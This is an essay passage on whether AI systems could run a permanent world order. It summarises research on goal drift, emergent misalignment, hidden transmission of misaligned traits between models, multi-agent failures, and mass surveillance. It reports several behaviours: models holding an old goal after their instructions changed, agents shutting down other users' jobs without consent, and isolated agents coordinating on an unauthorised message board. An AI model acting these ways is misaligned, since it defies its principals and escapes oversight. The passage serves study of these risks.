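Researchers have begun to measure how well current AI systems keep to their goals. In their *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models' standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. News reports and emails from people connected with the fund then pushed them towards the other goal without ordering them to switch.

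The drift score compares how much of its budget a model invested in the right stocks with and without this pressure. A model that invested 80 percent correctly without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when simply told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

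The models had more trouble in another version, where they first pursued profits as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, even after 64 rounds. In 240 runs it never put new money into the wrong stocks, though it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it already held.

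Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why models drift. When they replaced the record of the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the record but replaced the model's own replies with random text, models drifted more as the number of these replies grew. Models therefore seem to drift because they copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, rather than because they forget instructions far back in the text. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

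A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None drifted more than slightly in 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly, many continued its mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across versions of the test. Results in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

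This is a warning for an order that relies on resets, because a fresh copy of the ruler would still have to read earlier rulers' records to understand the situation, and might continue a predecessor's drift. Menon and colleagues also rewrote the standing instructions halfway through some runs, and Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Current models that seem steady may therefore sometimes be repeating earlier behavior rather than following the people who instruct them.

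AI agents can fail more suddenly on longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running AI agents, describes a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens (a token is roughly a short word). Capable models usually made a profit, but every model sometimes had a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to models running out of room for their records.

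The models in these tests are no longer the best available, and models improved a great deal between 2025 and 2026. But tests of this size cannot show that any model is reliable enough for permanent rule. A model with a 1 in 80 chance of failing in each run would get through 240 runs without a failure about 5 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10 million, testers would need about 30 million runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble the situations a world ruler would face.

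### Side effects of training

In the drift experiments, researchers gave models their goals as instructions. A permanent ruler would more likely get its goals from training, and further training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave such answers about half the time after similar training.

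Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues think the change depends on the intention the examples seem to show. A model that learns to deceive users about code may become more like a character who would deceive them about anything.

These results matter for permanence because they suggest that current models don't keep their values separate from what they know. A ruler whose goal was stored separately could learn a new skill without changing the goal. In current models, the same network holds both skills and values, so teaching one may alter the other. Finnveden and colleagues raised this possibility, but their only example was humans.

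Preventing misalignment during training seems to work better than trying to remove it later. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that exist before the harmful training begins. Adding these patterns to a model without the harmful training raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. Blocking them during the harmful training cut the rate from 27.7 percent to zero, but editing the model afterwards did not remove the tendency.

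*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) had more, but still only partial, success with a later correction. Adjusting a misaligned model's internal activity while it answered reduced the rate from 40.7 percent to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. An institution that found its ruler corrupted would therefore do better to return to a clean copy than to try to repair the corrupted one.

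The experiments probably overstate how easily ordinary training would corrupt a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection that training on only narrow examples is unrealistic, and that researchers should mix in harmless ones. Betley and colleagues report that in one such test, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the code examples were insecure. The experiments' percentages are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also says nobody yet knows why narrow training has such broad effects.

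Values can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards.

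Misalignment also passed from one model to another through training data that looked harmless. Researchers had a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code write number sequences, then removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They trained a copy of the original model, from before the insecure-code training, on what remained. It gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after another AI had filtered out anything suspicious.

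This worked reliably only when both models had the same starting point or very similar ones. Cloud and colleagues prove that, in that case, one small enough step of training on the first model's output will almost always move the second model towards the first, whatever the output is about. The proof doesn't show how large the change will be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole network. This explanation may not cover the OpenAI models in which the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how it trains them for customers.

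If the effect holds for more capable systems, a ruler that trained its successors on its own work could pass on a fault, or its loyalty, without any inspector finding it in the training data. The Concord could limit the danger by training successors from a different starting point, but it would then have to instil the original goal from scratch.

The models in these experiments are all far from able to rule the world, and later systems might keep their goals separate from their knowledge. But greater ability has not consistently helped so far. Newer models drifted less in the investment test, while Betley and colleagues found that the broad effects of narrow training were nearly absent in weaker models and more common in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. The Concord's founders therefore couldn't assume that a more capable ruler would keep its goals better.

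## Would the AI systems that run a world order stay united?

Even if the Concord's AI kept its goals perfectly, it would have to delegate, because it could not command armies, inspect cargo, repair power stations and settle land disputes in millions of places from one computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines a state with as many copies of a loyal digital mind as it has other residents, which on today's Earth would mean about eight billion copies. Each would do different work and remember different things. If some of them developed different goals, the Concord would again have factions made up of machines rather than people.

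A singleton would be in danger if its AI systems disagreed about who decides, or if so many of them ignored a decision that nobody could enforce it. Other disagreements alone would not end it, since Bostrom's definition allows as much variety as a liberal democracy does.

### A government of copies

Shulman, writing about emulated people, would keep such a workforce loyal by resetting it often. The state tests one person exhaustively, saves that person's mind as a file, and copies the file whenever it needs a soldier, an official or a police officer. It deletes each copy after a short period of work and starts a fresh one.

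This works only if the copies accept being deleted. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of emulations that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and thinks some people already hold views that would lead their copies to accept deletion. Someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters in survival might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, provided a copy made the night before carries on. A patriot who would die once for a country might agree to do it many times. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want them to get along. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A does best when B and C care equally about each other.

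The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) that sharing values is harder and less useful than Shulman assumes. In nature and in human organisations, small units share values much more closely than large ones do. The parts of one brain agree better than the members of a species, and a team agrees better than a nation. Hanson gives several reasons to expect the same of emulations:

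- In a large mind, values may be impossible to separate from everything else, so copies that adapt to different work may also come to value different things. Finding and removing these differences could be expensive.
- A state that always restarts from one file loses most of what its workers learn. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge specialists into one mind.
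- Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly.

Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would secure most of the same gains with fewer resources. In his view, Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than human ones, which is far from a world government.

Much of this reply concerns efficiency, and that part is stronger against Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would win in a competitive market than against a world order that already has no competitors. The Concord could tolerate inefficient generalists as long as they kept essential services running. But however rich the Concord became, divergence would still be hard to detect, and like-minded agents might still coordinate badly.

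### How copies come to differ

Copies are most obviously divided when each has goals about itself. If every member of a Politburo were a copy of Stalin and each wanted to rule, they would be rivals. A copied general who wants to go on existing has a reason to resist deletion. Newly designed AI systems might avoid this problem if their goals were only about the charter.

Local incentives can have the same effect on systems with no selfish character. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), researchers gave four copies of one language model access to a shared, renewable reserve of energy. They told each copy to keep its own electricity supply running but gave it no instruction to preserve the reserve. The copies drew too much from the reserve and defeated their own goal, a result the paper's subtitle calls "self-defeating over-appropriation". A world order would create such incentives whenever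 it made one system responsible for one province's harvest or one army's fuel.

Different experiences also lead copies that begin with the same aims to different judgments. Suppose one copy spends ten years investigating sabotage while another treats people injured in police raids. Both still want to uphold the charter, but they will probably disagree about how dangerous dissent is and how much force it justifies.

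The AI systems may also interpret the same rule differently. For example, a citizen might make a thousand digital copies of herself under a charter that promises every citizen one vote. If the northern electoral office counts her once and the southern office counts her a thousand times, the two may declare different winners. Loyal soldiers would then have a duty to obey the lawful government but no agreed way to tell which one that was. Greater loyalty to the charter would make the conflict worse, because each side would believe that giving way meant betraying it.

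Selection works more slowly. Suppose the Concord gives extra computing power each year to the departments with the best results, and they use it to run more copies of themselves. Some will do well because they are good at their work, and others because they are good at claiming credit. A variant that began as one system in a million and grew 1 percent a year faster than the rest would outnumber them after about 1,400 years, even if nobody chose that outcome.

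Selection can act only on differences that systems pass on, though. Biological evolution depends on copying errors, but Finnveden and colleagues expect digital error correction to reduce these to almost nothing in AI systems. Systems would still come to differ through their experiences, but a state that started every new system from the original file would not pass those differences on. The Concord would lose this protection if it let successful departments train their own successors, which it might want to do for the reasons Hanson gives.

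### A single interpreter

The Concord could keep the two electoral offices from dividing the country by having one body interpret the charter for everyone, as stored judges would rule on difficult cases. In the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, supervisors would check only that each other system had roughly accurate beliefs about what the interpreters would decide and was motivated to act on them. The first check has a clear right answer, which the supervisors can get by asking the interpreters. A system that did not understand a case would also ask them.

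The interpreters could spend far more effort on a hard question than any local office could, but their main advantage is that everyone gets the same answer. The charter doesn't address the voting question, and either ruling on it would keep the Concord together as long as both offices followed it.

Supervision by less-exposed copies could help here too. The copy that had spent ten years hunting saboteurs might need a copy started last week to approve its arrests. The newer copy would know less about sabotage, so a clever lie might fool it, but it would not have picked up the older copy's suspicions.

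Several interpreters would guard against the corruption of any one of them, but they would need a procedure, fixed in advance, for settling disagreements. They could vote, for example, and keep the previous ruling if the vote is tied. If they chose the procedure during a dispute, each would have a reason to favour the one that would let it win.

Shulman describes how systems with different loyalties might also hold together. Suppose two states, each run by copies of a different mind, want to ban a dangerous technology but do not trust each other. They could form joint inspection teams with members from both lineages. Every member would see the same evidence and have its own means of raising the alarm. Messages would be short and public, to leave little room for codes, and the states would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved condition so that they could not carry secrets home. Shulman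 thinks more and more lineages could join until the arrangement became a singleton. Its members could hold different values as long as a disloyal minority could not sabotage their decisions.

### How many traitors a vote can survive

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how large that minority can be. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine generals around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, who may do anything, including sending different messages to different people. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the plan the commander ordered. With ordinary messages, a group of n members can guarantee this with f traitors among them only if

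n ≥ 3f + 1

Three members therefore cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if even one is a traitor. Suppose the Concord's capital sends orders to a northern and a southern headquarters. The north receives "advance", but the south reports that it received "hold". Either the south is lying or the capital sent two different orders, and the north cannot tell which. It has to advance in case the capital is loyal. But if the capital is the traitor and did send "hold" to the south, the south has to hold for the same reason, and the two loyal headquarters do opposite things.

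Adding an eastern headquarters solves the problem. Each headquarters tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the capital orders an advance and the east is the traitor, the north and south each have "advance" from the capital and from each other, so both advance whatever the east says. If the capital is the traitor, all three headquarters report honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice, whatever the capital sent.

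The general result follows from the three-member case. If some method let 3f members reach agreement despite f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of those members and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that getting the loyal generals to attack within ten minutes of one another is as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

A Concord run by 1,000 command centres could tolerate at most 333 traitors. This is a stricter requirement than the one for stored data, where three copies are enough to correct one error because a single trustworthy machine can compare them. A government in which any member might be disloyal has no such machine.

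Signatures that nobody can forge would relax the limit. The north could then show the south the signed order it received, and two contradictory orders with the capital's signature would prove the capital disloyal. Lamport and colleagues show that loyal generals can then agree on how to treat an order however many traitors there are. Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the earlier paper that introduced the problem, is reported to show that 2f + 1 members are enough to handle f traitors with signatures. A majority vote needs the same number for the loyal members to control the result. But a world order that relied on signatures would have to keep its enemies from stealing the keys or breaking the code for as long as it lasted.

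### Faults that every copy shares

These limits concern only the number of traitors, whatever the reason for their disloyalty. If every member runs the same software, one hidden flaw could make all of them disloyal at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and adding more copies of the same software doesn't protect against it.

Suppose each command centre has an independent 1 in 100 chance of becoming disloyal, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that affects every centre. The table shows the chance, without signatures, that more than the permitted number become disloyal.

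| Command centres | Traitors they can survive | Chance of failure from separate faults | Chance including the shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 5.9 in 10,000 | 6.9 in 10,000 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.34 in 10,000 | 1.34 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.02 in 10,000 | 1.02 in 10,000 |
| 31 | 10 | less than 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding more copies cannot bring the last column below 1 in 10,000. Whether that is low enough for permanence depends on how often the Concord runs the risk. If the flaw could only have been there from the beginning, a 1 in 10,000 chance is small enough. If every yearly update brought a new 1 in 10,000 chance, the Concord would have a 50% chance of falling within about 7,000 years.

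Different designs would help. Suppose four teams each build a quarter of the command centres, and each design has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw. The Concord could survive the loss of any one design, and the chance of losing two or more would be about 6 in 100 million. However, the four designs would interpret the charter differently, so the Concord would have more disputes to settle. It would also have to be sure that the designs were independent, because teams that used the same training data, or trained their systems on one another's output, could all build in the same flaw.

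A traffic game gives a small example of copies of an AI model making the same mistake. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers repeatedly chose between two identical roads. People who received a warning moved to the emptier road, but AI agents running on the same model all predicted the same reaction from others and avoided that road. The pattern was complete in the main model without reasoning and in GPT-6 Luna, but did not appear in two other model families or in the main model with reasoning on. This suggests that a mixture of models might have used the roads better, though the study did not test mixed groups.

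An enemy could also deliberately look for a shared flaw. Finnveden and colleagues say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. Shulman's army of identical soldiers would be an especially good target, because anyone who stole the soldiers' file could experiment on a private copy until something made it switch sides, and then use the same trick on the whole army.

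### Teams of present-day agents

Present-day AI agents give some evidence on whether systems that start out alike will act together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The agents' goals did not conflict with one another. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the result showed which one the agents had put first.

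Teams of AI agents mostly gave safety less weight than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

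Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the program, so teams tested the whole program less often and noticed fewer dangerous results. They were also less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the models, the gap averaged 24 points and shrank to about 4 after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, this explanation worked clearly for only one model.

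Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for overall safety, with authority to change anyone's work. This supports the case for central interpretation, but it also lets one agent ruin everything. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

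Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to a government of rival ministries. They gave each user a separate agent and made the users share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. They compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models. Even when the agents could talk to each other, the teams did worse on average than the coordinator in all four settings.

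The computing budget scenario shows how this can get worse as teams grow. When teams went from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible result, against 64 percent for the coordinator. Agents from the GPT and Qwen families also shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so an order that rewarded results would tend to reward agents that overrode their colleagues.

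Other failures came from timing. When agents placed a group order, the agent that confirmed it had nearly always been sent the key request, but had read it by then only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Blocking confirmation until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the runs that Opus 5 had previously failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 45 percent. Allowing only a lead agent to confirm the order made almost no difference.

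In the clinic, better instructions were enough to fix the problem. Opus 5 teams given clear rules about when to move routine appointments succeeded in 95 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator without those rules. Many of these failures therefore look fixable, but each setting needed its own fix, and somebody had to notice the problem first. The largest teams had 52 agents, so the results are weak evidence of how eight billion would behave.

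AI agents can also cooperate when they are not supposed to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for days on a message board nobody had authorised. A world order would have to get its AI systems to cooperate in serving it while preventing them from cooperating against it.

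### Colonies that cannot ask

Distance would make it harder both to consult an interpreter and to vote. A message to Mars takes at most about 22 minutes, so an office there could still consult an interpreter on Earth. A colony 100 light years away would wait 200 years for an answer. Voting would take even longer, because the method Lamport and colleagues describe needs one more round of messages than the number of traitors it can tolerate. Tolerating ten traitors would take 11 rounds, or 1,100 years if members were 100 light years apart.

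An order could outlive the Sun by settling only a few neighbouring stars, which would keep communication delays to a few years. Across the whole galaxy the delays would be far longer, and each colony would have to interpret the charter for itself. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this is compatible with lock-in, because every expedition would carry the same goals, protected by error correction, and would stay true to them without further instructions. Colonies that later met might have developed different methods, but they would carry identical rules for settling such differences. Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to count these colonies as one, since he allows that individuals with the same fundamental values could together form an agency.

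*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) reaches a much bleaker result by assuming instead that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony acts independently, and that an unclaimed star belongs to whoever gets there first. A colony grows for a while and then launches ships, many of which are lost on the way. If a colony launches N ships and one in every A survives, it founds G = N/A new colonies.

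If G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can launch earlier or fly faster, accept heavier losses, and still keep up their numbers. They pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. By then, the colonists at the front are spending nearly everything on speed, whatever their ancestors wanted.

The two arguments disagree mainly about how much colonists vary. In Hanson's model, ships make short hops, so selection acts over many generations, while *Space races* notes that long-range settlement would involve only a few. Crossing the Milky Way takes about 10,000 generations in hops of ten light years, but only 100 in hops of a thousand. If each new colony had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the original goal, a line of colonies would have a 37 percent chance of keeping it all the way across with the shorter hops and a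 99 percent chance with the longer ones.

Even so, the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. If each had one colony and only one colony in a billion went rogue, there would be about a hundred rogue colonies, and Hanson's argument requires only one that is faster than its neighbours. That colony would have to be at the frontier to claim the stars ahead of it, because one far behind would find every nearby star already taken.

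The loyal colonies could respond by racing as well. Carrying the charter would hardly slow them down, since it would be a tiny part of the data a ship needs anyway, and they could pursue the founders' other aims once the frontier had moved on. Selection of this kind favours speed, which is compatible with many different goals. But a charter that required colonists to leave some stars untouched, or to stop and consult before moving on, would put them at a disadvantage against any rogue that ignored it. Stored goals therefore seem sufficient for an order that is willing to race, but much less secure for one that wants its colonies to show restraint.

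Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of our descendants at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". For a world order, that era would end when the first ships left. Until then, signals could cross between all its systems within a few minutes, so the order could still correct a misreading of the charter. After that, a correction travelling at the speed of light would gain only slowly on ships moving almost as fast, and the colonies it reached would decide for themselves whether to accept it.

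## How complete would enforcement have to be?

A permanent order has to close only its fatal gaps in enforcement, which is far less than total control. A gap is any action the order fails to see or stop, and it is fatal if it could end the order. Suppose the Concord's inspectors overlook a baker who is hiding income from the tax office and a group of engineers who are building a spacecraft in a disused mine. Only the spacecraft is a fatal gap, because the engineers could leave and found a rival, while the baker could cheat indefinitely without endangering the Concord's rule.

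That is still a very high standard. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to bring the Concord down. The number is invented but not outlandish. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment, and that would be over 8,000 people today. The Concord misses one attempt in a million, and one miss in a hundred ends its rule. Its yearly risk of collapse is

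10,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Its expected life is therefore about 10,000 years, and it has practically no chance of lasting a million. For a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be a thousand times lower. The table shows several ways to lower the risk that much.

| | Serious attempts a year | Share missed | Share of misses that end the order | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting a million years |
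| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Concord | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | practically 0 |
| Fewer attempts | 10 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| Better detection | 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| Sturdier institutions | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| Ten times better at each | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 90% |

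Surveillance mainly reduces the share of attempts that the order misses. The order can also reduce the number of attempts by keeping dangerous materials out of reach, and make the ones it misses less deadly by spreading copies of everything important around the world. Tenfold improvements in all three look more attainable than a thousandfold improvement in one.

Missing only one attempt in a million may also be easier than it sounds. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that any serious attempt to destabilise a whole order would probably take many actions with clear potential for danger. If a plot needs six such steps and the Concord has a 90 percent chance of noticing each, the probability that all six escape notice is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This assumes the chances are independent, but plotters who knew a certain model of camera was faulty might get all six steps past it.

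An order can also learn from its misses. The original Concord misses an attempt about once a century and has a 99 percent chance of surviving each miss. Suppose that after each miss it makes repairs that halve the rate of later ones. The intervals between misses will average 100 years, then 200, then 400, so only about 13 misses fit into a million years. The Concord survives all 13 with probability 0.99¹³, or about 88 percent, which is nearly as good as the lower rows of the table. But it has to find out about each miss, because otherwise only the plotters can learn from it, and its enemies must not learn faster than its police.

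### What it would have to prevent

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution would have to control both weapons and escape very reliably, and it might also have to control some ideas.

Weapons could threaten the Concord in two ways. Rebels might build up enough strength to hold territory against it, but even light surveillance should detect a build-up that large. Or they might try to destroy it, which would take a weapon that worked everywhere at once, because the Concord could rebuild from any surviving copy. A small laboratory might be able to make such a weapon, so preventing this could require extensive surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilisation would have to guard against such weapons to survive, whether or not its order was permanent.

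Escape threatens the order only until it has occupied every reachable place in space. After that, someone who steals a ship can't get beyond the order's control, so the theft is an ordinary crime.

Human dictatorships censor ideas largely because their own supporters might come to believe them. If the Concord's AI staff were reliably aligned, its human subjects could say what they liked about it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows two exceptions. Some AI systems might be stable only if they never encountered certain arguments (Finnveden and colleagues think this unlikely), in which case the order would have to stop people from inventing or spreading those arguments. The order might also rely on an older kind of AI because its goals were steadier, and would then have to prevent anyone from developing a better kind. This second exception could be large, because the Concord would have to know what everybody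 with enough computers was doing with them.

An order whose machines did all the essential work would in one respect have much less to enforce than earlier ones, because it wouldn't have to make people do anything. The Spartans had to make the helots farm, and would have starved if the helots had stopped. An order run on machine labor could ignore a general strike, and would only have to stop people from doing a few things.

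### The limits of human watchers

Watching one person around the clock takes more than four full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours. No state has had enough police to do this for more than a small part of its population.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, was unusually large. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept its files after reunification. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives East Germany's population as 16 million, so the Stasi had one employee for every 176 residents, or one for every 57 counting informers.

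With so few people, the Stasi had to be selective. Its staff wore postal uniforms and worked in hidden rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, where they filtered all the mail by set criteria. Machines for opening and resealing letters came into use from the 1970s, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, but people still had to read the letters.

The Stasi also had to store and interpret what it collected. The DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files* reports that about 51 kilometres of documents came from the Stasi's archives and another 60 kilometres came unsorted from employees' offices. Zatlin argues in *Out of Sight* that the Stasi undermined its intelligence gathering by separating observation from interpretation. His example is an industrial spy, so the argument may apply less well to surveillance at home, where the Stasi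 knew the society it was watching.

The Stasi had to spend some of its effort watching other enforcers. The Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei* describes how the Stasi used informers to spy on the border troops and police who helped it guard the frontier. This is the loyalty problem again, and the monitoring takes staff even when nobody is disloyal.

A secret police force with excellent information is of little use to a government that can no longer act on it, and East Germany fell because of that inability, not a lack of information. From 1977 a growing number of citizens applied to leave the country, eventually about 125,000. The state knew who they were from their applications, but it couldn't make them want to stay. After mass protests in the autumn of 1989, citizens occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on 4 December and stormed its Berlin headquarters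 six weeks later.

China relies on far fewer secret police, relative to its population, than East Germany did. The political scientist Minxin Pei, author of *The Sentinel State* (2024), pieced together their numbers from local government yearbooks. He told Kuo (2024), in *‘The Sentinel State’*, that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of officers to population, China would have 8.4 million. China makes up the difference by sharing the work among universities, state companies, neighbourhood committees and ordinary police.

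China has been much less sparing with informers. Pei roughly estimates in *China Leadership Monitor* that the most common type make up between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, compared with about 1.2 percent for the Stasi's informers. Most of what China's informers report is of little use against a plot. In Cheung's 2024 interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, Pei says that only about 3 percent of it concerns dissidents, banned religious groups and other supposed enemies. From the rest, officials learn what is going on in society, which may warn them of trouble but doesn't identify who will cause it.

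Pei estimates that two national watch lists in China cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. At politically sensitive times, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take 36 to 64 million watchers, and China has about 2 million uniformed police. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population turned to protest.

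He thinks its greatest weakness is that it watches known threats and can't foresee unknown ones. The protests against pandemic lockdowns in late 2022 surprised the government. They began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and the authorities in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing. The protests didn't bring the regime close to falling, but the Concord would need to do much better against people who had never attracted attention.

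### Evidence from facial recognition

AI systems can work every day and read every report. There is some evidence that a much simpler kind of AI already helps a government prevent unrest.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition in China by combining news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused the unrest it was meant to prevent.

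To get round this, the economists used the weather. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings. Beraja and colleagues asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where the police had already bought more AI. It did:

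| What the police had bought earlier | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
| --- | --- |
| One standard deviation more facial-recognition AI | falls by a quarter |
| One standard deviation more AI and cameras together | falls by about half |
| More high-resolution cameras alone | no effective reduction |

The result for cameras alone fits the Stasi's experience, since pictures are not much use unless a person or a machine can recognise the people in them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce the effect of the weather either, so the police purchases are less likely to be merely a sign of a well-run local government.

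The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, AI alone could plausibly have reduced unrest by anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI purchases also weren't random like the weather, so prefectures that bought a lot of AI may have differed from the others in ways the tests didn't detect. I still think the study is decent evidence that facial recognition suppresses some unrest.

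It is much weaker evidence about fatal gaps. If the estimated effect continued in a straight line, the weather would still have about half its usual effect in a prefecture with two standard deviations more AI than average. The Concord must catch all but one in a million serious attempts. Protests are also public and depend on large numbers of people who can be frightened into staying at home, whereas a few people building a weapon would try to stay hidden.

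Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. But Pei thinks Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on labour and organisation. He points out that people can defeat facial recognition with a mask and stop the police from tracking their phones with aluminium foil, but they don't know which colleague is an informer. Both can be true if cameras replace officers on patrol but not people who hear private conversations. Replacing informers as well would require machines present wherever those conversations happen.

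### The price of a watcher for everyone

*AGI and Lock-in* considers giving every person a personal AI watcher, which it assumes would be at least as good as a loyal human who never looked away. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and could probably perform at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. A watcher running on them would therefore cost about $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. It would also take 64 billion chips, but the world then had only enough to run a few million watchers.

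The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At that pace, the 2022 price of $10 would fall to between $1 and $5 by the end of 2026, and the total cost of watching everyone would be between $70 trillion and $350 trillion a year. Rents also depend on demand for chips, which has soared. Even the lower total is more than half of what the world produces in a year.

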